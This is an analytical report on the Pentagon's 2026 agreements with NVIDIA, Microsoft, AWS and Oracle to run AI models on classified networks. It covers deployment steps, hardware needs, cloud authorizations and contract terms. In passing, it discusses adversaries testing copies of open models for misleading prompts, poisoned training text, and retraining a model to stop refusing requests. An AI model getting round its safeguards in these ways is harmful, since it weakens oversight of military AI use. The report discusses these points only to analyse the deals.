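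NVIDIA could supply the Pentagon with processors, the software that runs AI models on them, or models. "AI Factory for Government", a blueprint NVIDIA published for federal agencies and their contractors, combines servers built around its Blackwell processors, the NVIDIA AI Enterprise software suite, and the Nemotron models. Customers can also use these with other companies' products. For example, NVIDIA's chips run Grok, and Nemotron works with free software that NVIDIA did not write. An agreement covering Nemotron therefore need not include hardware.

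The Journal stated that the agreement covers Nemotron but did not give a source. Two other accounts are consistent with that claim. In a Bloomberg article republished by ThePrint, an unnamed source spoke of the Pentagon's use of NVIDIA's "models, weights or other capabilities". On CNBC, Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", as quoted by Breaking Defense, and mentioned it separately from the infrastructure companies. The Journal described the NVIDIA and Reflection agreements as the two new deals that showed the Pentagon's interest in open models.

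No reliable source mentions a sale of chips under the agreement, including the Pentagon's release and the reports by Bloomberg, the Journal and Breaking Defense. The phrase "other capabilities" is broad enough to include software or even hardware, so the contract could contain more than the reporting shows. But a claim that NVIDIA agreed in May to supply the Pentagon with chips is a guess based on the company's main business.

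### The Nemotron 3 models

The current generation is Nemotron 3, which NVIDIA (2025) announced in three sizes in December 2025. Nano has 30 billion parameters, or weights, Super has about 100 billion, and Ultra was to have about 500 billion. When NVIDIA (2026) unveiled Ultra on June 1, it had 550 billion parameters and was due for release on June 4. Ultra was therefore not yet public when the Pentagon announced the agreement. Nano had been available for months, and NVIDIA had promised Super for the first half of 2026.

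All three use a mixture-of-experts design. Part of the network consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Nano uses at most 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so it can answer faster and more cheaply than a model of the same size that uses every parameter for every token.

NVIDIA built the family mainly for agentic, multi-step work. Nano can take in a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words, so an agent could refer to a long file of reports while it works. A military user might have Nano sort and summarize incoming messages and send only the difficult questions to a larger model.

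NVIDIA wrote in its December announcement that developers increasingly use proprietary models for the most advanced reasoning and open models to save money. The Pentagon nonetheless described all eight companies as "frontier" AI companies. NVIDIA later claimed "frontier-level intelligence" for Ultra, but it compared Ultra's speed and cost with those of other open models. The Pentagon's best reason to want Nemotron may be that it can keep and change the model, even if a proprietary one performs better.

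Along with the weights, NVIDIA published three trillion tokens of training data and the software it uses for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. NVIDIA calls the models open in both announcements but does not name their license in either. An open model's license can forbid certain uses or set conditions on changing the model, so the Pentagon had a reason to negotiate terms for files that anyone can download.

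### How an open model runs on an isolated network

A government team or its contractor first uses an ordinary computer with an internet connection to download the model from a public site such as Hugging Face, where NVIDIA posts it. The download contains the weights, split into large files, and some small files that describe the model's structure and how it divides text into tokens. The team also needs a serving program, which loads the weights and handles users' requests. Nemotron 3 works with several free ones, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and NVIDIA also offers Nano with its own serving software.

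The team then checks the download. It can compare the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one the publisher lists. A match means the copy is intact, but the original could still contain a fault, so the team also scans the files for malicious code and tests how the model behaves. Once the security staff are satisfied, someone carries the files across on an approved drive or sends them over a one-way data link.

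Inside the closed network, the team installs the serving program, loads the weights onto the chips and tests the system again. The system still needs authorization for that network, because a model published by NVIDIA does not come with security approval. An application can then send questions to the model, as the intelligence analyst's program did in the earlier example.

The team can also adapt the model. Suppose the team has 5,000 secret reports, each with a summary by an experienced analyst. A training program gives the model one report at a time, measures how far its predictions differ from the analyst's summary, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that summary more likely. After many rounds, the model writes summaries more like the analysts'. The new weights may also contain pieces of the secret reports, so the team has to protect the weights as secret and cannot send them to NVIDIA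 for help.

From then on, the model can run for years without a connection to NVIDIA. When NVIDIA publishes a better version, the team must bring it in through the same checks and repeat any special training. The team is also responsible for faults, because NVIDIA receives no error reports from the network unless someone sends them.

A proprietary model also needs a copy inside the closed network, but its maker can set conditions on where that copy goes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the military would use the company's tools in classified settings "only" on cloud networks. That excludes edge servers, which are computers placed close to the people or machines that use them, for example on a ship. The military can choose where to run an open model, provided the license allows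 it and the hardware can run the model.

### How many chips a model needs

The minimum memory needed to hold a model is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes. NVIDIA trained Ultra with a 4-bit format, which needs half a byte per parameter, or 275 gigabytes in total.

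The government blueprint recommends servers called HGX B200, which hold eight processors with about 180 gigabytes of memory each. Dividing 275 by 180 gives about 1.5, so the 4-bit version needs at least two processors. The 16-bit version needs seven. The same arithmetic for the whole family, using the announced sizes, gives these minimums:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | 180 GB chips | Memory at 4 bits | 180 GB chips |
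|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30 billion | 60 GB | 1 | 15 GB | 1 |
| Super | about 100 billion | 200 GB | 2 | 50 GB | 1 |
| Ultra | 550 billion | 1,100 GB | 7 | 275 GB | 2 |

Ultra's mixture-of-experts design uses only about a tenth of its parameters on each token, but the chips still have to hold all of them because the next token may need different experts. A working system also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress and for the extra scaling numbers that the 4-bit format stores. Serving thousands of people at once would take many copies of the model and many more chips. But a single server can hold the largest Nemotron, so a military unit could run it for a small group without a giant data center.

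### Palantir's Nemotron product

In June 2026, Palantir, the company behind Maven, began offering US agencies a product that packages much of this work. It uses Nemotron to build custom models that run on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to unsecured networks. Agencies can train the models on their own data and own the resulting weights, according to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*. Palantir's software controls which data each model and user can access.

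If an agency owns the weights, it could change supplier and keep a model it has spent a year training on its own records. But it would lose Palantir's controls and Palantir's connections to its data, and rebuilding those might take longer than replacing the model.

NVIDIA mentions national security in its post, but its examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways, and it does not mention the May agreement. The product is therefore a later commercial route into government, not evidence of what NVIDIA agreed to in May. Palantir could probably bring Nemotron into Maven quickly, since it already runs other companies' models there. But when Michael described Maven in September, he mentioned only ChatGPT and Grok as the replacements its users had.

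### The terms NVIDIA reportedly accepted

One unnamed person familiar with the agreement told Bloomberg that NVIDIA promised to add no restrictions of its own in either its usage policies or its model licenses. The person said the company also agreed to "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions", including the development of autonomous weapons. NVIDIA did not immediately comment.

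"Development" could cover very different uses. An engineer might ask Nemotron to write and test a drone's navigation software, so the model would help build the weapon but play no part in using it. Or the military might put a small model aboard the drone to help choose targets. The reported terms clearly allow the first use, and nothing in Bloomberg's account rules out the second if it is legal.

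The same person said the Pentagon's use of NVIDIA's models would respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under the law. Bloomberg noted that this commitment includes no clearly stipulated way to monitor or evaluate the use. The commitment adds little protection, because the Constitution already binds the Pentagon. Such a clause would be useful if it gave someone a way to check compliance, but NVIDIA apparently has none.

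The Pentagon could have downloaded Nano in December like anyone else, without an agreement. Neither side has explained its reasons for signing one, but one likely reason is the license. A promise that no present or future license will restrict military use removes a legal risk, especially for weapons work. The Pentagon may also have wanted engineering help or early access to Ultra, and its release said the companies would "provide resources" for deployment.

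### Does openness make a military model safer?

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argues that open models are better than closed ones for many national security purposes because their attributes are fully known and users can easily adapt them. "Safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source," he told the head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in a conversation the Journal quoted. NVIDIA also says in its post on Palantir that outside researchers can find weaknesses and biases that a single organization would miss.

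The Pentagon can test an open model as often as it likes, with secret questions it would not want to show a supplier, and can be sure it is using the version it tested. Reviewers can also search NVIDIA's published training data for errors or text that someone planted to influence the model. Few of these checks are possible when a company keeps both its weights and its training data private.

"Fully known" goes too far, however. Anyone can copy Ultra's 550 billion parameters, but reading them is not enough to predict how the model will respond to every battlefield report, so testers still have to try it. An enemy can run millions of experiments on its own copy to find wording that misleads the model, and some of those tricks might still work after the Pentagon has adapted its version. NVIDIA does not address this danger in its post.

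Another objection is that NVIDIA can neither monitor the model nor withdraw it. If a military team retrained Nemotron to stop refusing certain requests, NVIDIA would have no way to know. If NVIDIA discovered a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version and warn users, but it could not make the Pentagon install it or delete the old copy.

The Pentagon has reason to see this as an advantage. After the Venezuela raid, Michael feared that a supplier's software might stop working in the middle of an operation, and NVIDIA cannot switch off a copy it does not control. But for anyone who shares Anthropic's or Senator Warren's concerns, the same independence removes one of the few outside checks on how the military uses AI. Huang's argument does not settle this dispute because, although better testing can make a model more reliable, a reliable model can also carry out a harmful order more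 effectively.

Releasing an open model reduces a developer's control over its use, but a proprietary license does not guarantee a quick exit either. The military was still using Claude two months after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. A proprietary developer can, however, refuse to deliver the next version or set conditions for delivering it. If NVIDIA stopped publishing new models, the Pentagon would still have every version it had already copied.

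Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, because organizations that run open models need processors and NVIDIA sells them. The Trump administration has its own reason to favor open models. Officials told the Journal that the United States needs alternatives to the open models that leading Chinese companies hope to sell abroad.

### How NVIDIA's chips reach classified networks

NVIDIA's hardware usually reaches government users through other companies. Dell, HPE, Supermicro and other companies build its processors into servers, and cloud companies buy the servers and rent out time on them. When a cloud company puts these servers in a classified cloud region, the Pentagon pays that company for computing and may have no contract with NVIDIA for the chips.

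NVIDIA did not need the May agreement to offer its technology through cloud providers and defense contractors. It names CoreWeave and Oracle as cloud providers that support its government blueprint. Astris AI, a Lockheed Martin company, is adding NVIDIA's software to a system it sells for classified work.

The Pentagon also has processors of its own. It wrote in its latest budget documents that it wants to move on from "funding scattered clusters" of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip NVIDIA is best known for. The phrase implies that parts of the department already have GPUs, but it does not show how many, who made them or which are on classified networks.

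### The $30 billion Artificial Intelligence Arsenal

To replace those clusters, the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The money would pay for protected data centers at several sites and an initial set of GPUs and AI supercomputers for them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The data centers would be accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, which are secure enough to handle some of the government's most closely held intelligence.

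A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would be "government-owned". This is the main difference from the cloud, where the military rents machines that a company owns. With its own data centers and an open model, the Pentagon could run an AI system that no cloud company or model developer could shut down. The Pentagon would still depend on chip makers for replacements and each new generation of hardware.

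Other accounts give different totals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a $4.2 billion purchasing line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. These are probably overlapping parts of one plan, so adding them would count some money twice.

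DefenseScoop's report does not name a chip supplier. NVIDIA would be a strong candidate for much of the order, but the Pentagon could also buy from rivals such as AMD. Any sale would need its own contract, and the request is not evidence that the May agreement included chips.

The plan's weak point is how the administration wants to pay for it. The Pentagon divided its $1.45 trillion budget into about $1.1 trillion of regular annual spending and $350 billion that would go through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service lists artificial intelligence among the priorities for which the Pentagon requested reconciliation money. Defence Blog found that the $4.2 billion line depends entirely on that money.

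Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's budget chief, said in April that the department had used this route to fund one-time increases and to gain flexibility over when to commit the money. Legislators from both parties disliked it. According to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending—and the Future of Trump's Battleship*, Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for defense spending, complained that the Pentagon had taken ten months to explain how it would use the $150 billion it received this way in 2025. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the Pentagon had committed only half of that money almost a year after Congress approved it.

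The regular spending bills offered little help over the summer. None of the committee versions took account of the reconciliation request, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). Picon (2026) reported in June, in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, that the House bill had also gained language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases.

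Reconciliation moved slowly. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, and the House passed one in July that provided $60 billion for defense, about a sixth of the request. The Senate postponed its vote, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, and still had not voted by the midterm elections. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that on November 12, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January.

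His own party's leaders were doubtful. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on November 18 it was an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any smaller bill would have to cover the cost of the operations in Venezuela and Iran.

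In November, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their regular spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists munitions, missile defense, fighter jets and drones among the main beneficiaries, but not the AI Arsenal. A temporary funding bill would not solve the problem either. As CSIS explains, the Pentagon cannot start new programs under one unless Congress grants an exception, and the $4.2 billion infrastructure line had no funding in earlier years. Unless Congress finds the money, the Pentagon will have to keep renting much of its computing power for classified AI from cloud companies.

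## Microsoft and Amazon Web Services: hosting AI on classified clouds

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) already rent classified computing power to the Pentagon, and the evidence best supports hosting as their role in the May agreements. The clearest official statement came from Emil Michael, who classed both as infrastructure companies on CNBC on May 1, separate from the makers of open-source and proprietary models.

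Michael added, according to DefenseScoop, that the Pentagon had "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary". Both kinds of model need a data center to run in. Microsoft and AWS may supply models as well as data centers, since both companies develop them and AWS offers two of its own on its secret cloud.

### Inside a classified cloud region

An ordinary cloud region is a group of data centers with separate power supplies and network connections, so work can move to another site if one fails. A classified region has the same design but no connection to the public internet. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement*, part of its main cloud contract, lists what the Pentagon expects of the companies that run classified regions.

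Staff who run a secret region need a Secret clearance. Staff who run a top-secret region need a Top Secret clearance and access to sensitive compartmented information, the intelligence material that agencies restrict most tightly. They must normally be US citizens. The company must be able to change its hardware or software within eight hours of a government order to fix a critical vulnerability. The Pentagon may send in teams certified by the National Security Agency to attack the cloud as a foreign state would. Some of these attackers act as someone who has physical access to the machines but cannot log in.

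Each cloud service needs its own approval. Microsoft publishes a table of its government cloud products with a column for each Impact Level. DISA has authorized Microsoft's secret cloud at Level 6. Microsoft's top-secret cloud is authorized under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rules for approving computer systems.

Microsoft lists no Level 7 authorization. The planned successor to the Pentagon's main cloud contract, described in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026), also covers Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and work up to top secret, with no mention of Level 7. If the Pentagon counts Microsoft's top-secret cloud as an "IL7" environment, it is probably referring to the Directive 503 authorization.

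### From the model maker to a user on a secret network

Michael had practical reasons for not replacing Claude immediately. He told a Washington conference in May that connecting a model to a classified system takes much more work than running it on a public cloud, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Neither Microsoft nor AWS publishes its exact procedure, but the main steps can be inferred from how isolated clouds work.

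Suppose a Navy planning office wants to use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the secret network. If the model were open, the office could download the weights itself. OpenAI doesn't give customers the weights of GPT-5.2, so it licenses a cloud company to hold a copy. The company first runs the model in its ordinary data centers, on the same kind of chip as in its classified region. If the classified region has older chips or too few of them, the company has to install newer or additional ones before it can continue.

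Next, the company packs the weights and serving software into encrypted files, scans them, and moves them into the closed region by drive or one-way link, as with an open model. The link has a transmitter on the open side and only a receiver on the closed side, so software can go in but secret data can't come out.

Cleared employees inside the region then decrypt the files and load the weights onto the servers. Customers' programs send text to an address on the secret network, and customers never handle the files. This protects the model maker's property, though the maker must still trust the cloud company's staff. Microsoft could reduce that dependence with "confidential" virtual machines, which it made available at every level of classification in March 2026, according to its government-cloud blog, *Azure Government*. These use hardware to protect data while a program is working on it,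 making it harder for even insiders to read. But they run on AMD's general-purpose processors, and most of the computation for large models happens on graphics chips, so the machines could protect only part of the process.

The service also needs authorization at that level of secrecy. The Navy office must then order it, which takes an average of 45 business days under the Pentagon's cloud contract, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). A senior official must accept the remaining security risk of the office's own system. An administrator can then create accounts and connect the planning software to the model.

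A planner's question then takes the same path as the intelligence analyst's in the earlier example. OpenAI does not see the question or the answer, or learn how often the Navy uses its model.

Microsoft has to repeat much of this work for every new version, so classified users can fall behind. On September 9, 2026, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for Microsoft's unclassified government cloud. It did not mention the secret and top-secret clouds, where the newest OpenAI model Microsoft had announced was still GPT-5.2. Microsoft may have installed newer models there without announcing them.

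### Microsoft's classified AI services

Microsoft runs a cloud for secret data, with three regions, and a separate cloud for top-secret data. Its main AI product on both is Azure OpenAI, which lets customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers.

Microsoft put GPT-4 into the top-secret cloud for testing in 2024, but the service was not yet authorized for regular use. Authorization came in January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that 26 more products, including Azure OpenAI, had been approved for top-secret work. FedScoop reported that agencies could now use GPT-4o in that cloud. According to Microsoft (2025), DISA also authorized Azure OpenAI for Level 6 in early February.

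Microsoft installed NVIDIA's H200 graphics chips in both clouds in December 2025, one example of NVIDIA hardware reaching classified networks through a cloud company. In January 2026, Microsoft announced GPT-5.2 for both clouds in *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026), but did not say which chips run the model.

DISA had approved an OpenAI service for secret data by early 2025, which contradicts the common claim that Claude was the only advanced AI model approved for classified networks until early 2026. DefenseScoop reported more accurately that, of the models from the four companies with 2025 contracts, only Anthropic's had become part of the Pentagon's classified "workflows", through Palantir. The military could have used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, but had built its most important classified AI system around Claude.

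The OpenAI spokesperson's statement on May 1 that the company's tools were not yet deployed on classified defense networks also seems to conflict with Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 on its classified clouds more than three months earlier. The spokesperson was probably talking about OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon, under which the company was still setting up its tools. Or perhaps no military office had connected to the Microsoft version, or all its users were in civilian intelligence agencies.

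Microsoft also develops its own AI models, but its announcements about the classified clouds focus on OpenAI's. Its April 2025 post describes tools for running open-source models from its catalog and for building custom ones. Public evidence therefore supports describing Microsoft as a host for proprietary models and, potentially, open ones.

### AWS's classified AI services

AWS has hosted classified clouds for longer. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* dates the company's first top-secret region, Top Secret-East, to 2014 and its first secret region to 2017. AWS announced a second secret region, Secret-West, in June 2025 and planned to open it by the end of that year, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). By July 2026, cleared defense contractors could use it too, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *AWS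 launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*. That helps the Pentagon indirectly, because a contractor can build and test a secret system in the same kind of cloud where the military will run it.

Public evidence for a second top-secret region is thinner. All Global News' *AWS Opens Top Secret Region for US Government* quotes an AWS blog post by Max Peterson announcing that the company is accredited to run top-secret work in a region called Top Secret-West.

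AWS's main AI service is Bedrock, which gives customers access to several companies' models through one interface. In the top-secret cloud, Bedrock began with an Anthropic model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists the three models Bedrock offered when it reached the Secret-East region in November 2025: Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic's line for government customers, and Amazon's own Nova Lite and Titan Text Embeddings. Nova Lite is a low-cost general model. Titan converts text into numbers so that a program can find documents with similar meanings.

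The Pentagon's break with Anthropic therefore affected AWS's classified AI catalog more than Microsoft's. Apart from Claude, AWS had announced only a small Amazon model and a search tool for its secret region. It may have added others without announcing them, but it had an obvious reason to want more model makers on its classified clouds.

OpenAI became a candidate just before the May agreements. Its newer models went on sale through Bedrock in a limited preview on April 28, the day after OpenAI and Microsoft restructured their partnership, according to Info-Tech Research Group. The change gave OpenAI more freedom to sell through other clouds. In June, OpenAI's GPT models and NVIDIA's Nemotron were approved up to Level 5 on GovCloud, AWS's cloud for unclassified government work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

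AWS later added two versions of GPT-5.6 to GovCloud (*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), followed four days later by SpaceX's Grok 4.6 (AWS, 2026). GovCloud customers can also use Claude Opus 4.8, which AWS (2026) announced in June, months after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A model may be listed in a cloud catalog even if the Pentagon does not permit its staff to use it.

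None of these announcements covers the secret or top-secret regions. AWS hosts models from three companies on the May list (OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX), but public evidence shows them only on its unclassified cloud. The table compares what Microsoft and AWS have announced.

| | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Secret cloud | Three regions | Secret-East and Secret-West |
| Top-secret cloud | Yes; number of regions not given | Top Secret-East; Top Secret-West on thinner evidence |
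| Main AI service on both | Azure OpenAI | Bedrock |
| OpenAI models | GPT-5.2 on secret and top-secret clouds | Announced for unclassified cloud only |
| Anthropic models | None announced on classified clouds | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 (secret) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (top secret) at launch |
| Company's own language models | None announced on classified clouds | Nova Lite and Titan Text Embeddings (secret) |

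### The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability

The Pentagon could already buy these services through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract awarded in December 2022. Under it, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete to provide computing, storage and related services at every level of classification. The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion, according to MeriTalk, and the Pentagon spends money only when a military organization places a task order describing what it needs.

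All four JWCC companies are on the May list. The other four, SpaceX, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Reflection, are best known in this context for models, and they need classified data centers to run them in. This split supports Michael's division between model suppliers and infrastructure companies, although Google belongs in both groups.

MeriTalk counts more than $3.9 billion in task orders. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had formally committed $1 billion by September. Both figures can be right, since an order may include work for later years that the government has not yet funded. AWS had received $564 million of the committed money (55%) and Microsoft $291 million (28%). Those amounts cover all cloud services, so they do not measure either company's share of classified AI. But Alee Long, who manages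 the contract at DISA, told AFCEA that most of the work is at Levels 5 and 6, so secret computing is a substantial part of it.

The Department of Defense's amended work statement for JWCC provides for three years and two optional one-year extensions, though MeriTalk calls it a ten-year contract. The first extension runs through November 27, 2026, and the second through November 27, 2027. The Pentagon very likely needs the second, because it was still inviting bids for a replacement in September 2026. DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026) records new Navy orders in June, after the May announcement.

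The replacement has two parts. The first, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, is for large cloud companies and has a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. DISA asked for bids in September, with a deadline of October 6. The second, a contract called Premier, will cover smaller providers and separate software products. Washington Technology reports that DISA expects to award it in the third quarter of 2027. Draft documents for the new marketplace show that the Pentagon wants AI tools at all classification levels, including in places with poor or no connections, according to MeriTalk. A company that wins a place could sell much more classified AI hosting, but the Pentagon will choose the winners in a separate competition.

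### What the May agreements added

By May 1, Microsoft and AWS already had secret and top-secret clouds, AI services authorized to run on them, and a contract through which the military could order them. Either the agreements added something else, or the Pentagon was announcing what was already available to it.

Defense officials had been trying to expand the terms of use since the fall of 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting republished by ThePrint. After the break with Anthropic, they hurried to get companies to accept "expanded usage terms for their models and infrastructure on secret and top-secret networks". The word "infrastructure" suggests that the Pentagon wanted broader terms from hosts as well as from model makers.

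The Pentagon's wording gives this some support. The last paragraph of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* praises model developers that allow "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions". Bloomberg's unnamed source quoted the same words from NVIDIA's terms. The Pentagon was therefore probably working from standard language, and may have put something similar in its agreements with Microsoft and AWS. No one has published either agreement, so this remains an inference.

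Cloud companies have terms of use that they could give up in a Pentagon agreement. In September 2025, Microsoft shut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, which the company said its terms forbid. Microsoft could enforce that rule without owning an AI model because it controlled the computers. A Pentagon official worried about suppliers withdrawing during an operation would have noticed that a cloud company could do so.

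The agreements may also have added capacity. The Pentagon wrote that all eight companies "will provide resources" for deployment, which for a cloud company could mean more graphics chips in its classified regions or more engineers to install models. Neither Microsoft nor AWS has announced an expansion that it attributes to the agreement.

The companies disclosed little. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment. Tim Barrett, the AWS spokesperson, said his company had supported the military for more than a decade and looked forward to "continuing to support the Department of War's modernization efforts". The word "continuing" would fit an agreement that set new terms for existing work, as would the fact that the two sides were still negotiating the night before the announcement. But a company would say the same about almost any deal with an old customer.

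### Whose rules apply to a hosted model?

A military office that uses a hosted model depends on at least two companies, and their rules may differ. For example, an intelligence unit might want to use GPT-5.2 on Microsoft's secret cloud to search location records that the government bought from a data broker, including some about Americans. Existing law may allow the search, and Microsoft may have agreed to allow any lawful use, but OpenAI negotiated extra wording about domestic surveillance in its own deal with the Pentagon.

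If the unit gets the model through OpenAI's contract and Microsoft only provides the computers, OpenAI's wording applies. The effect of that wording would depend on the exact text, but the Pentagon would have accepted it directly.

If the unit instead orders Azure OpenAI from Microsoft through JWCC, the contract is between the Pentagon and Microsoft, and OpenAI is not a party to it. The surveillance clause in OpenAI's own contract with the Pentagon would still apply if it covers OpenAI's models wherever the military obtains them. If it covers only services under that contract, the unit could use the same model for the same search without that restriction.

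The license between OpenAI and Microsoft might also limit what Microsoft can permit. Microsoft could then have promised the Pentagon more than it had the right to give. OpenAI would have a complaint against Microsoft but might have no direct claim against the military, and the search could continue while the companies argued.

Claude on AWS would probably work differently. AWS generally requires commercial Bedrock customers to accept the model maker's terms as well as its own. If the classified version follows that practice, Anthropic's terms would bind the military directly. AWS could promise that its servers and its Nova model are available for any lawful use, but it could not waive Anthropic's restrictions on Claude.

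When two sets of terms apply to one request, the stricter set normally determines what the customer may do, unless the contracts provide otherwise. A permissive agreement with either OpenAI or the host would therefore have limited value if the other could still object. This best explains why the Pentagon sought "lawful operational use" from infrastructure companies already working on its classified networks.

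The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the model maker's rules matter even when another company delivers the model. The military used Claude in classified work through Palantir, yet it spent months negotiating with Anthropic. It would have had less reason to do so if Palantir's consent had been enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the talks also covered Anthropic's direct contract with the Pentagon.

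Michael responded that no supplier should set such rules, and he repeated this to DefenseScoop. That is a negotiating position, and the Pentagon can put it into effect only by getting each supplier to agree or by doing without those that refuse.

The JWCC work statement does not settle the conflict either. It requires a cloud company to keep control of its hardware and core software. If someone else owns the equipment, the owner must give the government at least 120 days' notice before ending the company's control. But the control requirement excludes third-party products sold through the cloud company's marketplace, so it may not cover a hosted model. It also deals with security rather than permitted uses.

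A request can also fail for technical reasons, even if the contracts allow it. The cloud company may run a filter that blocks certain questions, which cleared staff can change or remove. The model may also refuse because of its training, and it will keep that behavior when its weights are copied into the closed region. Only someone with access to the weights can retrain the model, and for a proprietary model that is usually the maker. The Pentagon's request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates" shows it understood that being allowed to ask a question does not guarantee a useful answer.

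Enforcing a usage rule is even harder, because OpenAI cannot see what users type on an isolated cloud unless it has cleared employees there or the host shares its records. Microsoft and AWS have cleared employees on site, but neither has disclosed whether it reviews classified requests for misuse. A host that has agreed to allow every lawful use would have little reason to check whether the military was following another company's stricter rules.

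## Oracle: infrastructure for other companies' models

Oracle is best known for database software, but it also rents out computing power, some of it in classified cloud regions. Its role in the May agreements is easier to identify than those of SpaceX, NVIDIA, Microsoft or AWS because Emil Michael described it in Oracle's press release.

### What Oracle and Michael described

Oracle (2026) wrote in its May 1 release that it delivers "high-performance, cost-effective infrastructure" and builds AI into its business software. It said that together these let the Pentagon "build, deploy, and scale any model, without vendor lock-in". Oracle named no model and gave no price or start date.

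An intelligence unit that had trained its own model on intercepted radio messages could use Oracle's infrastructure by renting servers in an Oracle classified region and loading the weights onto them. A supply officer who already tracks spare parts in an Oracle program might instead get built-in AI, such as a button that explains a shortage or drafts an order using a model that Oracle had chosen.

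Michael mentioned only infrastructure, saying the agreement gives the department the "secure, high-performance infrastructure" it needs to run AI on its most sensitive systems. On CNBC the same day, he had named Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies without placing Oracle, and this statement puts it in the same group. Companies often draft such quotations for officials to approve, so the wording may be Oracle's. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer put his name to it, and it describes the agreement itself rather than Oracle's business in general.

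The Air Force was already buying both kinds of product. EnvZone's *Oracle Secures $88.1M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Program Services* (2026) reports that the Air Force ordered Oracle's cloud services on January 30 under a shared cloud program, with the order running to December 2028. According to ERP Today's *US Air Force Awards Oracle $88M to Expand Cloud One Modernization*, the order covers several classification levels and includes Oracle AI Database 26ai, a version of the company's main product with AI functions. The Air Force initially committed only $280,000 of the order's $88.1 million.

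### Ten government regions

Oracle said in the May release that it has ten cloud regions for "the US government and its customers". They cover Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, top secret work, and special access programs, which are secret programs with extra restrictions. To join a special access program, such as the development of a new stealth aircraft, a person needs both a clearance and approval by name from the program's managers.

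Oracle did not say how many of the ten regions are classified, so the total is a poor measure of its capacity for classified AI. On its defense cloud page, Oracle distinguishes its US Defense Cloud, which is authorized for Levels 2, 4 and 5, from its National Security Regions, which handle secret and top secret work. Oracle says on its National Security Regions page that its top secret data centers meet the standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the kind of secure site the Pentagon wants for its AI Arsenal.

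Oracle does not use the term "IL7" in the release or on either page. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) gives both the Pentagon's wording, IL6 and IL7, and Oracle's list, which goes from IL6 to top secret and special access programs. The Pentagon's "IL7" most likely refers to Oracle's top secret regions and perhaps its special access ones. As with Microsoft, the formal basis for the top secret regions is Intelligence Community Directive 503. Oracle's defense page calls all its National Security Regions "IL6–authorized", although Level 6 only goes up to secret.

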